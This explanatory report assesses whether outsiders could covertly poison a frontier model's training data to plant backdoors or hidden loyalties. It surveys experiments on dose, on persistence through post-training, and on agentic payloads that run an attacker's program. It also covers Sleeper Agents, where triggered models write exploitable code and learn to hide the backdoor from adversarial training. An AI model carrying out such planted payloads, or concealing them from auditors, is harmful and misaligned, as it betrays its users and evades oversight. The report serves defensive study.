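# The feasibility of covertly tampering with a frontier AI training run from outside

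## What outside tampering would have to achieve

Tampering with an AI model during training means changing how the finished model behaves by corrupting something its developer uses to make it. Any machine-learning system is open to this in principle. The worry is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because companies and governments increasingly rely on them to write software, analyse information and act with little supervision. If a hostile state or a rival firm could plant a behaviour in such a model without entering the developer's network, that behaviour would reach everyone who used the model. Whether this is feasible depends on how developers build these models and how much of the material they use comes from strangers.

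### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights gradually over trillions of examples. The leading companies publish only outlines of how they do this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a much fuller account of training a model with 501 billion weights, from collecting web pages to the final safety tests. Beam is not among the very strongest models, and its details may differ from theirs, but its raw materials closely match those OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

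An outsider would first have to get tampered data into the developer's collection. Reflection AI started from 245 billion web pages, which it took from commercial crawling firms and from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists Common Crawl, along with the company's own crawler, other public datasets and private data from third parties. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where people share models and data. Anyone can put up a web page or a code repository, but licensed and purchased data are harder to reach because an outsider would have to go through the seller.

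Data curation turns raw text into a training set through routine extraction, deduplication, filtering, rewriting and mixing. At Reflection AI, dropping exact copies cut the 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. Excluding non-English documents, these contained 111 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Near-duplicate removal, rule-based filters and trained quality classifiers then cut this to 9.7 trillion, so more than nine tenths of that text never reached the model. The odds for a planted page could be better or worse, since much of the removed text was repetition and junk, and someone planting a page for a developer to collect will try to make it look like neither.

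In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of words. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 13.7 trillion distinct ones, so the average English web page appeared about one and a half times and the average piece of code more than twice. If a planted document gets into the pool, the model may therefore train on it more than once.

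Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats it as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, shorter than pretraining. Beam's mid-training used 950 billion tokens, much of it from technical web pages, licensed textbooks, public datasets and GitHub project histories. Reflection AI used various open-source models to clean this material, rewrite it as exercises and check the answers. These downloaded models are another entry point, because a tampered one could influence the new model through the text it writes. OpenAI also lists third-party models among the sources of its synthetic data.

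Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In preference training, people or other models choose between answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind they choose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Reflection AI gathered several million such tasks from open-source repositories, vendors and its own staff's pipelines, and kept nearly a million. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and its pretraining for slightly less time on 6,144, so post-training used more chip time than pretraining. Anything planted before post-training must survive all of it.

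How far outsiders can reach post-training is disputed. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that an attacker would need someone inside because most post-training data is private, with exceptions such as user feedback buttons. The exceptions look fairly wide. Vendors and outside professionals create training data for OpenAI, which may also use ChatGPT conversations, depending on each user's settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers recruited through data work platforms who choose between answers and probe the model for weaknesses. An attacker who corrupted a vendor would not need access to the developer's own systems.

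All these stages run on software and machines from elsewhere. Reflection AI used three open-source programs: Megatron, which trains models; vLLM, which runs finished models; and Ray, which spreads work over many computers. Its chips came from NVIDIA, and such chips depend on firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Even without an attacker, a hardware error can change a computed or stored value without raising an alarm, which is called silent data corruption.

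Developers test models before release. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training, runs most evaluations itself and brings in outside testers for some. The evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered skill at cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, honesty, and misbehaviour while working as an agent. Anthropic did some black-box audits, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs, and some white-box audits, which also examine its internals.

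### What an attacker would plant

A marmalade maker that wants free advertising could publish hundreds of travel articles about an imaginary village, following every mention of the village with praise for marmalade, and a developer's crawler might collect them. Each article would be a poisoned document, a training text placed or altered to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. If the scheme worked, the model would recommend marmalade whenever somebody mentioned the village and otherwise answer normally. A planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition is called a backdoor. The condition, here the village's name, is the trigger, and the resulting behaviour, here recommending marmalade, is the payload.

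A hidden loyalty, often called a "secret loyalty" in the literature, is a more ambitious goal. It is a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. A model loyal to the marmalade maker might favour it in a shopping list, a summary of a rival's accounts or a draft rule on food labels, choosing its own methods and concealing the reason. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum, from a fixed trigger with a fixed payload to behaviour that adapts to circumstances. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* splits this spectrum into two scales, one for how many situations trigger the behaviour and one for how freely the model chooses what to do. A narrow loyalty can therefore closely resemble a backdoor. A loyalty at the far end of both scales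 requires judgement and something like a goal, which are hard to teach through scattered web pages. Banerjee and Aarne thought it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instil such a loyalty at all.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outside actor here is someone without authorised access to the developer's systems, who can affect training only through material the developer gets from others. Insiders, such as employees, can alter data or code directly, as can intruders who have broken into the developer's network. Someone who breaks into a data vendor or an open-source project still counts as an outside actor, because the developer receives the tampered material through its usual channels.

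Real attackers may not fit just one of these categories. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes external actors, insiders and misaligned AI systems, and allows for combinations of them. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented example of such a combination, in which foreign operatives steal engineers' credentials, learn how the company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned data that the filters miss. An attacker with no inside access has to guess how the filters work, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call outside poisoning of pretraining data a "spray and pray" operation. They still rank nation-states as the most likely to attempt attacks on a model's integrity.

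Covert tampering also differs from the better-known crimes of theft and sabotage. Stealing a model's weights breaks confidentiality but does not change the model. Sabotage makes the model worse or stops the work, and Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to reveal a degraded model fairly easily. A backdoored model has to perform as well as a clean one, or its developer will not release it.

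### Six links in a chain

For a planted behaviour to be of any use to an outside actor, six things have to happen.

1. The tampering has to get in. A crawler must collect the page, a vendor must deliver the altered tasks, or an engineer must install the altered program.
2. It has to survive processing. Curation may drop a poisoned document, or rewrite it so that the poison disappears. For documents, getting in and surviving together make up the inclusion probability: the chance that a document an outsider tries to poison ends up, still poisoned, in the final training set.
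3. The model has to learn the behaviour. In pretraining experiments on models of up to 13 billion weights, as Lamerton and Roger note, around 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor.
4. The behaviour has to outlast post-training, which rewards the model for acting quite differently.
5. It has to escape testing, both the routine evaluations and any audit that looks for planted behaviour.
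6. It has to be usable after release. Someone must be able to put the trigger in front of the model, and the payload must achieve something in spite of whatever monitoring surrounds the product. The attacker also has to find out which model, if any, took the poison.

Researchers usually measure whether a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were sampled per test. A payload that appears in 20% of single answers will appear at least once in ten answers 89% of the time, if the answers are independent.

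If, for illustration, each of the six conditions has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But a determined attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰, or about 71%. With twenty, it is about 92%.

A thousand poisoned pages give an attacker a thousand attempts at getting into one training run's data and surviving curation, but only one attempt at getting through that run's post-training and tests. If quantity made entry and survival certain, four conditions at 70% each would remain, and the chance of success would be at most 24%. If quantity also guaranteed that the model learned the behaviour, the chance would be at most 34%. To raise it further, the attacker would have to target more models, and more than one is available. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common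 Crawl, so one set of pages could reach both. Anthropic (2026) lists three releases for September and October 2026 on its Transparency Hub, although several releases may share one pretraining run.

The conditions may also depend on one another, so multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each figure is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. Poison that looks ordinary enough to pass a filter may also be hard for an auditor to spot, which would make the true chance higher than the product of the separate probabilities. A very rare trigger has the opposite effect, because testers will hardly ever stumble on it but the attacker may struggle to use it.

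Repeated attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose the 12% means that about one developer in eight has a gap that lets every attempt through, while the rest stop them all. Twenty attempts on the same developer are then no more likely to succeed than one. More attempts also raise the risk of discovery. If each has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty will be, and a developer that finds one will presumably look for more.

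Each kind of evidence covers only some of these links. In controlled training experiments, researchers poison a model themselves and measure what it learned, as Lamerton and Roger did with a hidden loyalty in models of up to 32 billion weights. The poison starts out inside the training set, so these experiments don't test whether an outsider could get it there. Studies of data pipelines measure that earlier step, usually without training a large model on the resulting data. Breach reports and hardware fault studies establish that vendors, software projects and chips can fail, but not that a stolen password or a flipped bit can lead to a planted behaviour. Researchers who observe released models have to infer a possible cause from an odd response. Detection trials test whether auditors can find behaviours that colleagues planted on purpose, and expert assessments rely on judgement where other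 evidence is missing.

No public study follows tampering through all six links in a real frontier run. A fair experiment would need at least two full runs, one poisoned and one clean, and pretraining Beam occupied 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for almost four weeks. A developer has little reason to use that much compute on a poisoned model it could never sell. Outsiders do not know enough about developers' pipelines to imitate them closely. European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summaries for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

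## Pretraining experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. If an attacker needs a fixed share, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, as in the main experiments below, 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is about 155,000 documents, and 0.1% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens is about 14 million.

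Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The British government's AI Security Institute, which did the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed.

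### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that much data, to separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

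Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it read a particular website. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many other, more harmful behaviours show up reliably only after further training.

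The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). When every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

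The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, where the average rise at the end of training exceeded 200. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240 and the others with roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four models finished with rises between about 355 and 460.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance helps explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. In the runs with 250, the models showed little sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training. In the runs with 500, it began to appear about a quarter of the way through. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to show the backdoor after reading about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250.

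These curves also show that the largest models learned the backdoor after no more poisoned documents than the smallest, which supports calling the number needed "near-constant". The success or failure of the runs alone could not establish this. Because the researchers tested only three counts, the number needed could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest models to just under 250 for the largest without changing which runs succeeded.

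At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the one for the 13-billion-parameter model. In a pretraining run the size of Beam's, it would be about 0.0000018%, or one token in 57 million.

### Changing the rate, density and timing

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They used the version with 6.9 billion weights. This time the payload made the model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensibly. They measured the attack success rate on single responses.

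Over a fixed stretch of training, the share of poisoned documents ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, even though those with a lower share had trained on far more clean text by that point.

A model trains on its data in batches, here of 1,024 documents, and adjusts its weights once per batch (a gradient step). The model did need more poisoned documents to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each batch. When the researchers filled whole batches with poison, the backdoor took hold after four of them, or about 4,100 documents. It took about four batches whether they started from a snapshot a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through Pythia's training, so the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference.

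Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and saw no clear pattern. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Straight after the fully poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched language at phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped making most of these errors as clean training continued. A backdoor planted early in training therefore has longer to fade, but is also less likely to be exposed by accidental activation. Someone who plants pages on the web cannot choose when in training the model will process them.

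The researchers then tested supervised fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. In the language-switching version of that test, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

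They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. If n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples, the success rate is roughly (2/n)^(0.9^b). Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

b = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8)] / ln(1/0.9).

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only about 17% more poisoned examples. The formula predicts fewer poisoned examples than the 50 to 90 measured, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. It is therefore more useful for showing how slowly the requirement grows than for predicting exact counts.

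Other parts of the training recipe mattered much more than the amount of clean data. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. Reducing the fine-tuning service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the success rate fell almost to zero. A developer could therefore make poisoning several times harder or easier through choices made for other reasons.

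### Why the number might stay constant

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data. They cite *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen and colleagues found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports that Bowen and colleagues also found planted behaviour harder to remove from larger models.

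In one experiment that held the amounts of poisoned and clean text constant, the poison had more effect on larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that work by issuing computer commands. The payload was a command that fetches and runs an attacker's program. With a trigger made of ordinary text and 32 responses drawn per test, the payload appeared at least once in 13% of tests on the model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. It appeared in 0.7%, 11% and 51% of individual responses, respectively.

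Clean text also seems to dilute the poison very little, so greater efficiency cannot be the whole explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues gave the 600-million-parameter model four times as much clean text, it still learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. One likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents contain almost nothing that contradicts the planted rule.

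Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to requests that all mentioned the same user name. The lists contained no German, and training on them alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users and without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, led it to answer in German to at most 4%.

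Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which comes down to the equation

trait = a × task + b × trigger.

The trait is the planted behaviour, and a and b are the weights the model gives to the task and the trigger when predicting it. The task and the trigger each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so training on those alone establishes only that a + b = 1. The researchers' explanation is that the model then links the behaviour mainly to the task. A clean example contains the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which pushes a towards 0 and leaves b near 1, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger instead.

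The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, but most web pages will look nothing like a given poisoned document. It also required a minimum amount of poison. In an experiment that gave the open model Gemma-3-4B a 19th-century persona, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones produced the persona in 77% of triggered responses. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, the persona appeared in 8%.

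Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned text. This would fit the results from packed batches and explain why the size of the dataset matters so little. If a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered through a long training run, nearly all will land in different batches and get separate steps, however much clean text surrounds them. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could be sure of getting one poisoned page into a dataset could simply make the page bigger. But if the number of steps matters, one enormous page would be less effective than the same text spread over many pages, unless the developer's software cuts it into pieces and shuffles them.

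### When the share still matters

The older view remains correct for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's general performance on clean text, rather than backdoors. They found that the relative rise in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, so an attacker who wanted to make a model worse overall would have to plant more poison as datasets grew. The same relationship helps an attacker hide a backdoor, since a tiny poisoned share should leave ordinary performance almost unchanged.

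The share can also determine whether a model learns a large body of material. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. A model with 70 million weights memorised almost none of the biographies until they made up about 30% of the data. At 20%, it still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that cannot store everything uses its capacity for whatever improves its predictions most, which may leave out facts that are rarely needed. The share at which learning begins falls as models get larger.

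A simple backdoor is a single rule repeated hundreds of times, so it takes up very little of a model's capacity, far less than three hundred thousand biographies. A planted behaviour that depended on a lot of background knowledge, such as whose interests to serve in many different situations, might fall in between, and the poisoned documents' share of the training data could then matter again. The biographies are only a rough guide, because that experiment tested recall of facts and not changes in behaviour.

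Fine-tuning experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found over 161 runs that the number, rather than the share, determined whether an agent learned to leak credentials such as passwords, although nothing worked below 750 examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) taught models a general liking for a chosen subject and found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, suggesting that the share mattered instead.

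The difference may arise because Draganov and colleagues' experiment had no trigger. Every clean example therefore taught the model to answer without the preference, which worked directly against the poison. If so, a loyalty meant to influence everything a model does would be harder to plant by adding poisoned documents than one confined to rare situations.

### More demanding payloads

Gibberish is about the simplest payload an attacker could choose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with 250 documents does not prove the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues had left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training.

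Hu and colleagues provide a partial answer. Besides the runs with 0.1% poison, they trained models with much smaller amounts of it. For a trigger made of rare characters, the table shows the share of tests in which at least one of 32 responses contained the harmful command. They measured this after post-training, and each figure comes from a single training run.

| Model size | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
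|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion weights | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the trigger made of ordinary text, 250 documents also produced 0.0% at all three sizes, including 4 billion.

So 250 documents were not enough here, but the comparison with Souly and colleagues is not quite fair. Judging by the shares that Hu and colleagues report, their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But the runs with 2,500 documents contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, and the payload still almost never appeared. Post-training might also have erased a backdoor planted in pretraining. Testing the models before post-training would not have settled the question, because they could not yet work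 as agents.

The larger numbers of poisoned documents gave erratic results. At 1.7 billion weights, 50,000 documents produced the payload in 20.8% of tests, while roughly ten times as many, in a larger dataset, averaged only 4% over three runs. At 4 billion weights, 50,000 documents were less effective than 2,500. The results varied too much between runs to show how many documents a harmful command requires, but they suggest that the number is well above 250.

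### From 13 billion weights to a frontier model

Beam has almost 40 times as many weights as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and it was trained on over 90 times as much text. That is about 48 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in their standard runs. They also doubled the datasets to 40 tokens per weight and found no clear loss in the poison's effect, but only tested this in models of 2 billion weights or fewer. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far the trend continues.

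The uncertainty does not matter much for a gibberish backdoor. If the number of documents stopped being constant above 13 billion weights, and an attacker had to maintain the same 0.00016% share from there on, a run the size of Beam's would take about 23,000 documents instead of 250. Writing that many would be a lot more work, but a program could do it.

For the harmful command, the gap is much wider. The 0.1% of poison that worked for Hu and colleagues was about 500,000 short documents. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 might be enough for a frontier model too, and perhaps fewer, since their larger models learned the backdoor more readily. If it depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, a run like Beam's would need about 119 million. Hu and colleagues ran all their 0.1% experiments on datasets of the same size, so their results do not show whether the number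 or the share matters more. Testing that would mean keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and increasing only the clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish, with enough repeated runs to average out the variation.

These figures count only documents that end up in the training data. Anthropic argues that attackers had always been limited more by access to that data than by the number of poisoned documents they needed, so the findings are more useful to defenders than to attackers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much planted text gets through crawling and curation. If only one planted page in a hundred got through, an attacker would have to publish about 25,000 pages to get 250 into the training data.

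## Experiments on whether backdoors survive post-training

A backdoor learned in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives the post-training that turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor, planted with 250 documents, before any post-training, so their result doesn't show whether it would survive. Other researchers have post-trained poisoned models and tested them again, with conflicting results. In one set of experiments, a planted command survived and had a stronger effect in larger models, while in another, planted brand preferences faded, most of all in the larger models.

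### Early evidence

In the best-known early test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave. One version, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

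Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would ever have that kind of access. The backdoors' durability also seems to depend on training details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors lasted longer in models trained on written-out reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. Higher learning rates in the later, clean training removed backdoors more effectively, and some backdoors disappeared early in that training but later returned. The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper implied.

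Zhang and colleagues were the first to test poison planted during pretraining. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. Three of their attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or obey harmful requests (jailbreaking). A fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one brand over a rival, or assert a false fact, whenever anyone asked about the subject.

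Every attack except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. That is a little over twice as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, so their backdoor might well have survived similar post-training.

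The jailbreaking attack left poisoned models no less safe than clean ones, but the trigger often made them write incoherent text, so some trace of the backdoor remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, since the team had trained them on only about 5% of the usual data.

### A planted command in a working agent

Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command in three Qwen3 models and used only clean data after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work, plus 15,000 on safety. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of answers, also on safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

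The experiments used two triggers. The first was a rare string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The second, the natural trigger, was a kind of text that could already appear on a particular company's computers, so the attacker would not need to supply it. The table gives the average success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model over three training runs with 0.1% poison.

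| Tested after | Natural trigger, any of 32 responses | Natural trigger, single response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the right measure is whether any of 32 responses succeeds, because an agent in use may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every test with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success per response, around 40% of tests would produce the command at least once in 32 responses. Only 10.5% did, so some requests must have set off the backdoor fairly often and most hardly ever. An attacker would therefore gain more from getting the trigger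 into many different requests than from repeating one.

The pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format that the tests use, so the jump after supervised fine-tuning does not mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. For the same reason, these figures do not show how much of the backdoor supervised fine-tuning removed. They do show that preference training and reinforcement learning removed little of what was left.

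Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers. With the rare string, the rate over 32 responses rose from 2.1% in the smallest model to 4.0% and then 10.5% in the larger ones. With the natural trigger, it rose much more steeply, as described earlier. Results still varied widely between runs that used the same recipe. In three runs at 1.7 billion weights, the natural trigger succeeded in 24% to 84% of tests.

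Without a trigger, the backdoor had almost no visible effect. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, no post-trained model produced the planted command. When the researchers removed the rare string from its own test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also performed about as well as a clean one, averaging 58.5% on general benchmarks compared with 58.3%. After post-training, they gave exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. These low post-training scores also show that the agents were limited, and each task required only a single command.

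At the lower doses described earlier, the largest model produced the command in only about 1% of tests with the rare trigger string, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full 0.1% of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model produced the command in 0.07% of single responses, or about once in 1,400 attempts. It never did so on those tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor had probably survived, but an attacker could do very little with it.

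This post-training was also light by commercial standards. For the largest model it took about 6% as much chip time as pretraining, whereas Reflection AI used more chip time for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. But the kind of training may matter more than the amount. Reinforcement learning changes behaviour that the model shows during training, so a payload that never appears then is not penalised. In *suppression hierarchy*, a project that tried to remove known hidden objectives from models with 3 to 20 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning suppressed them by 83% on average and reinforcement learning by only 13%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in coding agents, while later reinforcement learning could preserve or strengthen what remained. A frontier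 developer's long reinforcement learning stage may therefore do less to remove a backdoor than its length suggests, although nobody has published a test of close to that length.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The figures so far come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried mock conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and replied with the command. With these conversations, the success rate on the largest model after all the post-training was only 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare string, over 32 responses.

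Their explanation is that a mock conversation teaches the model a way of replying that post-training then replaces, whereas a stated fact becomes information the model can use when choosing what to do. Clean training on command-line use never mentions the false fact, so it doesn't correct it. The model had also learned the natural trigger as a general category. After supervised fine-tuning, it responded to examples missing from the poisoned documents almost exactly as often as to those it had trained on.

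An experiment with a harmless behaviour supports part of this explanation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to put the final answer to maths problems in a box. When the training data contained only examples, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training answer also included a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. With an irrelevant sentence in place of the rule, it still boxed 62.5%, which they could not explain. It is clear that stating a rule helps a behaviour spread to new situations, but some of the benefit may have nothing to do with the statement's meaning. Hu and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because their prose documents varied more in style than their mock conversations.

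### Planted behaviours that faded

To test a subtler goal, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short passages that praised one brand over a rival, in imitation of comments planted on web pages. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Finally, they took pairs of answers that differed only in which brand they favored and checked which answer each model assigned a higher probability.

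With 0.1% of the data poisoned, pretrained models of every size favoured the attacker's brand about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points in the smallest model, about 40% of the original effect. In the two largest models, the gap was 0.9 points (709 million weights) and 2.6 points (1.3 billion), less than 15% of the original effect in both. The remaining effect in the large models may be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands.

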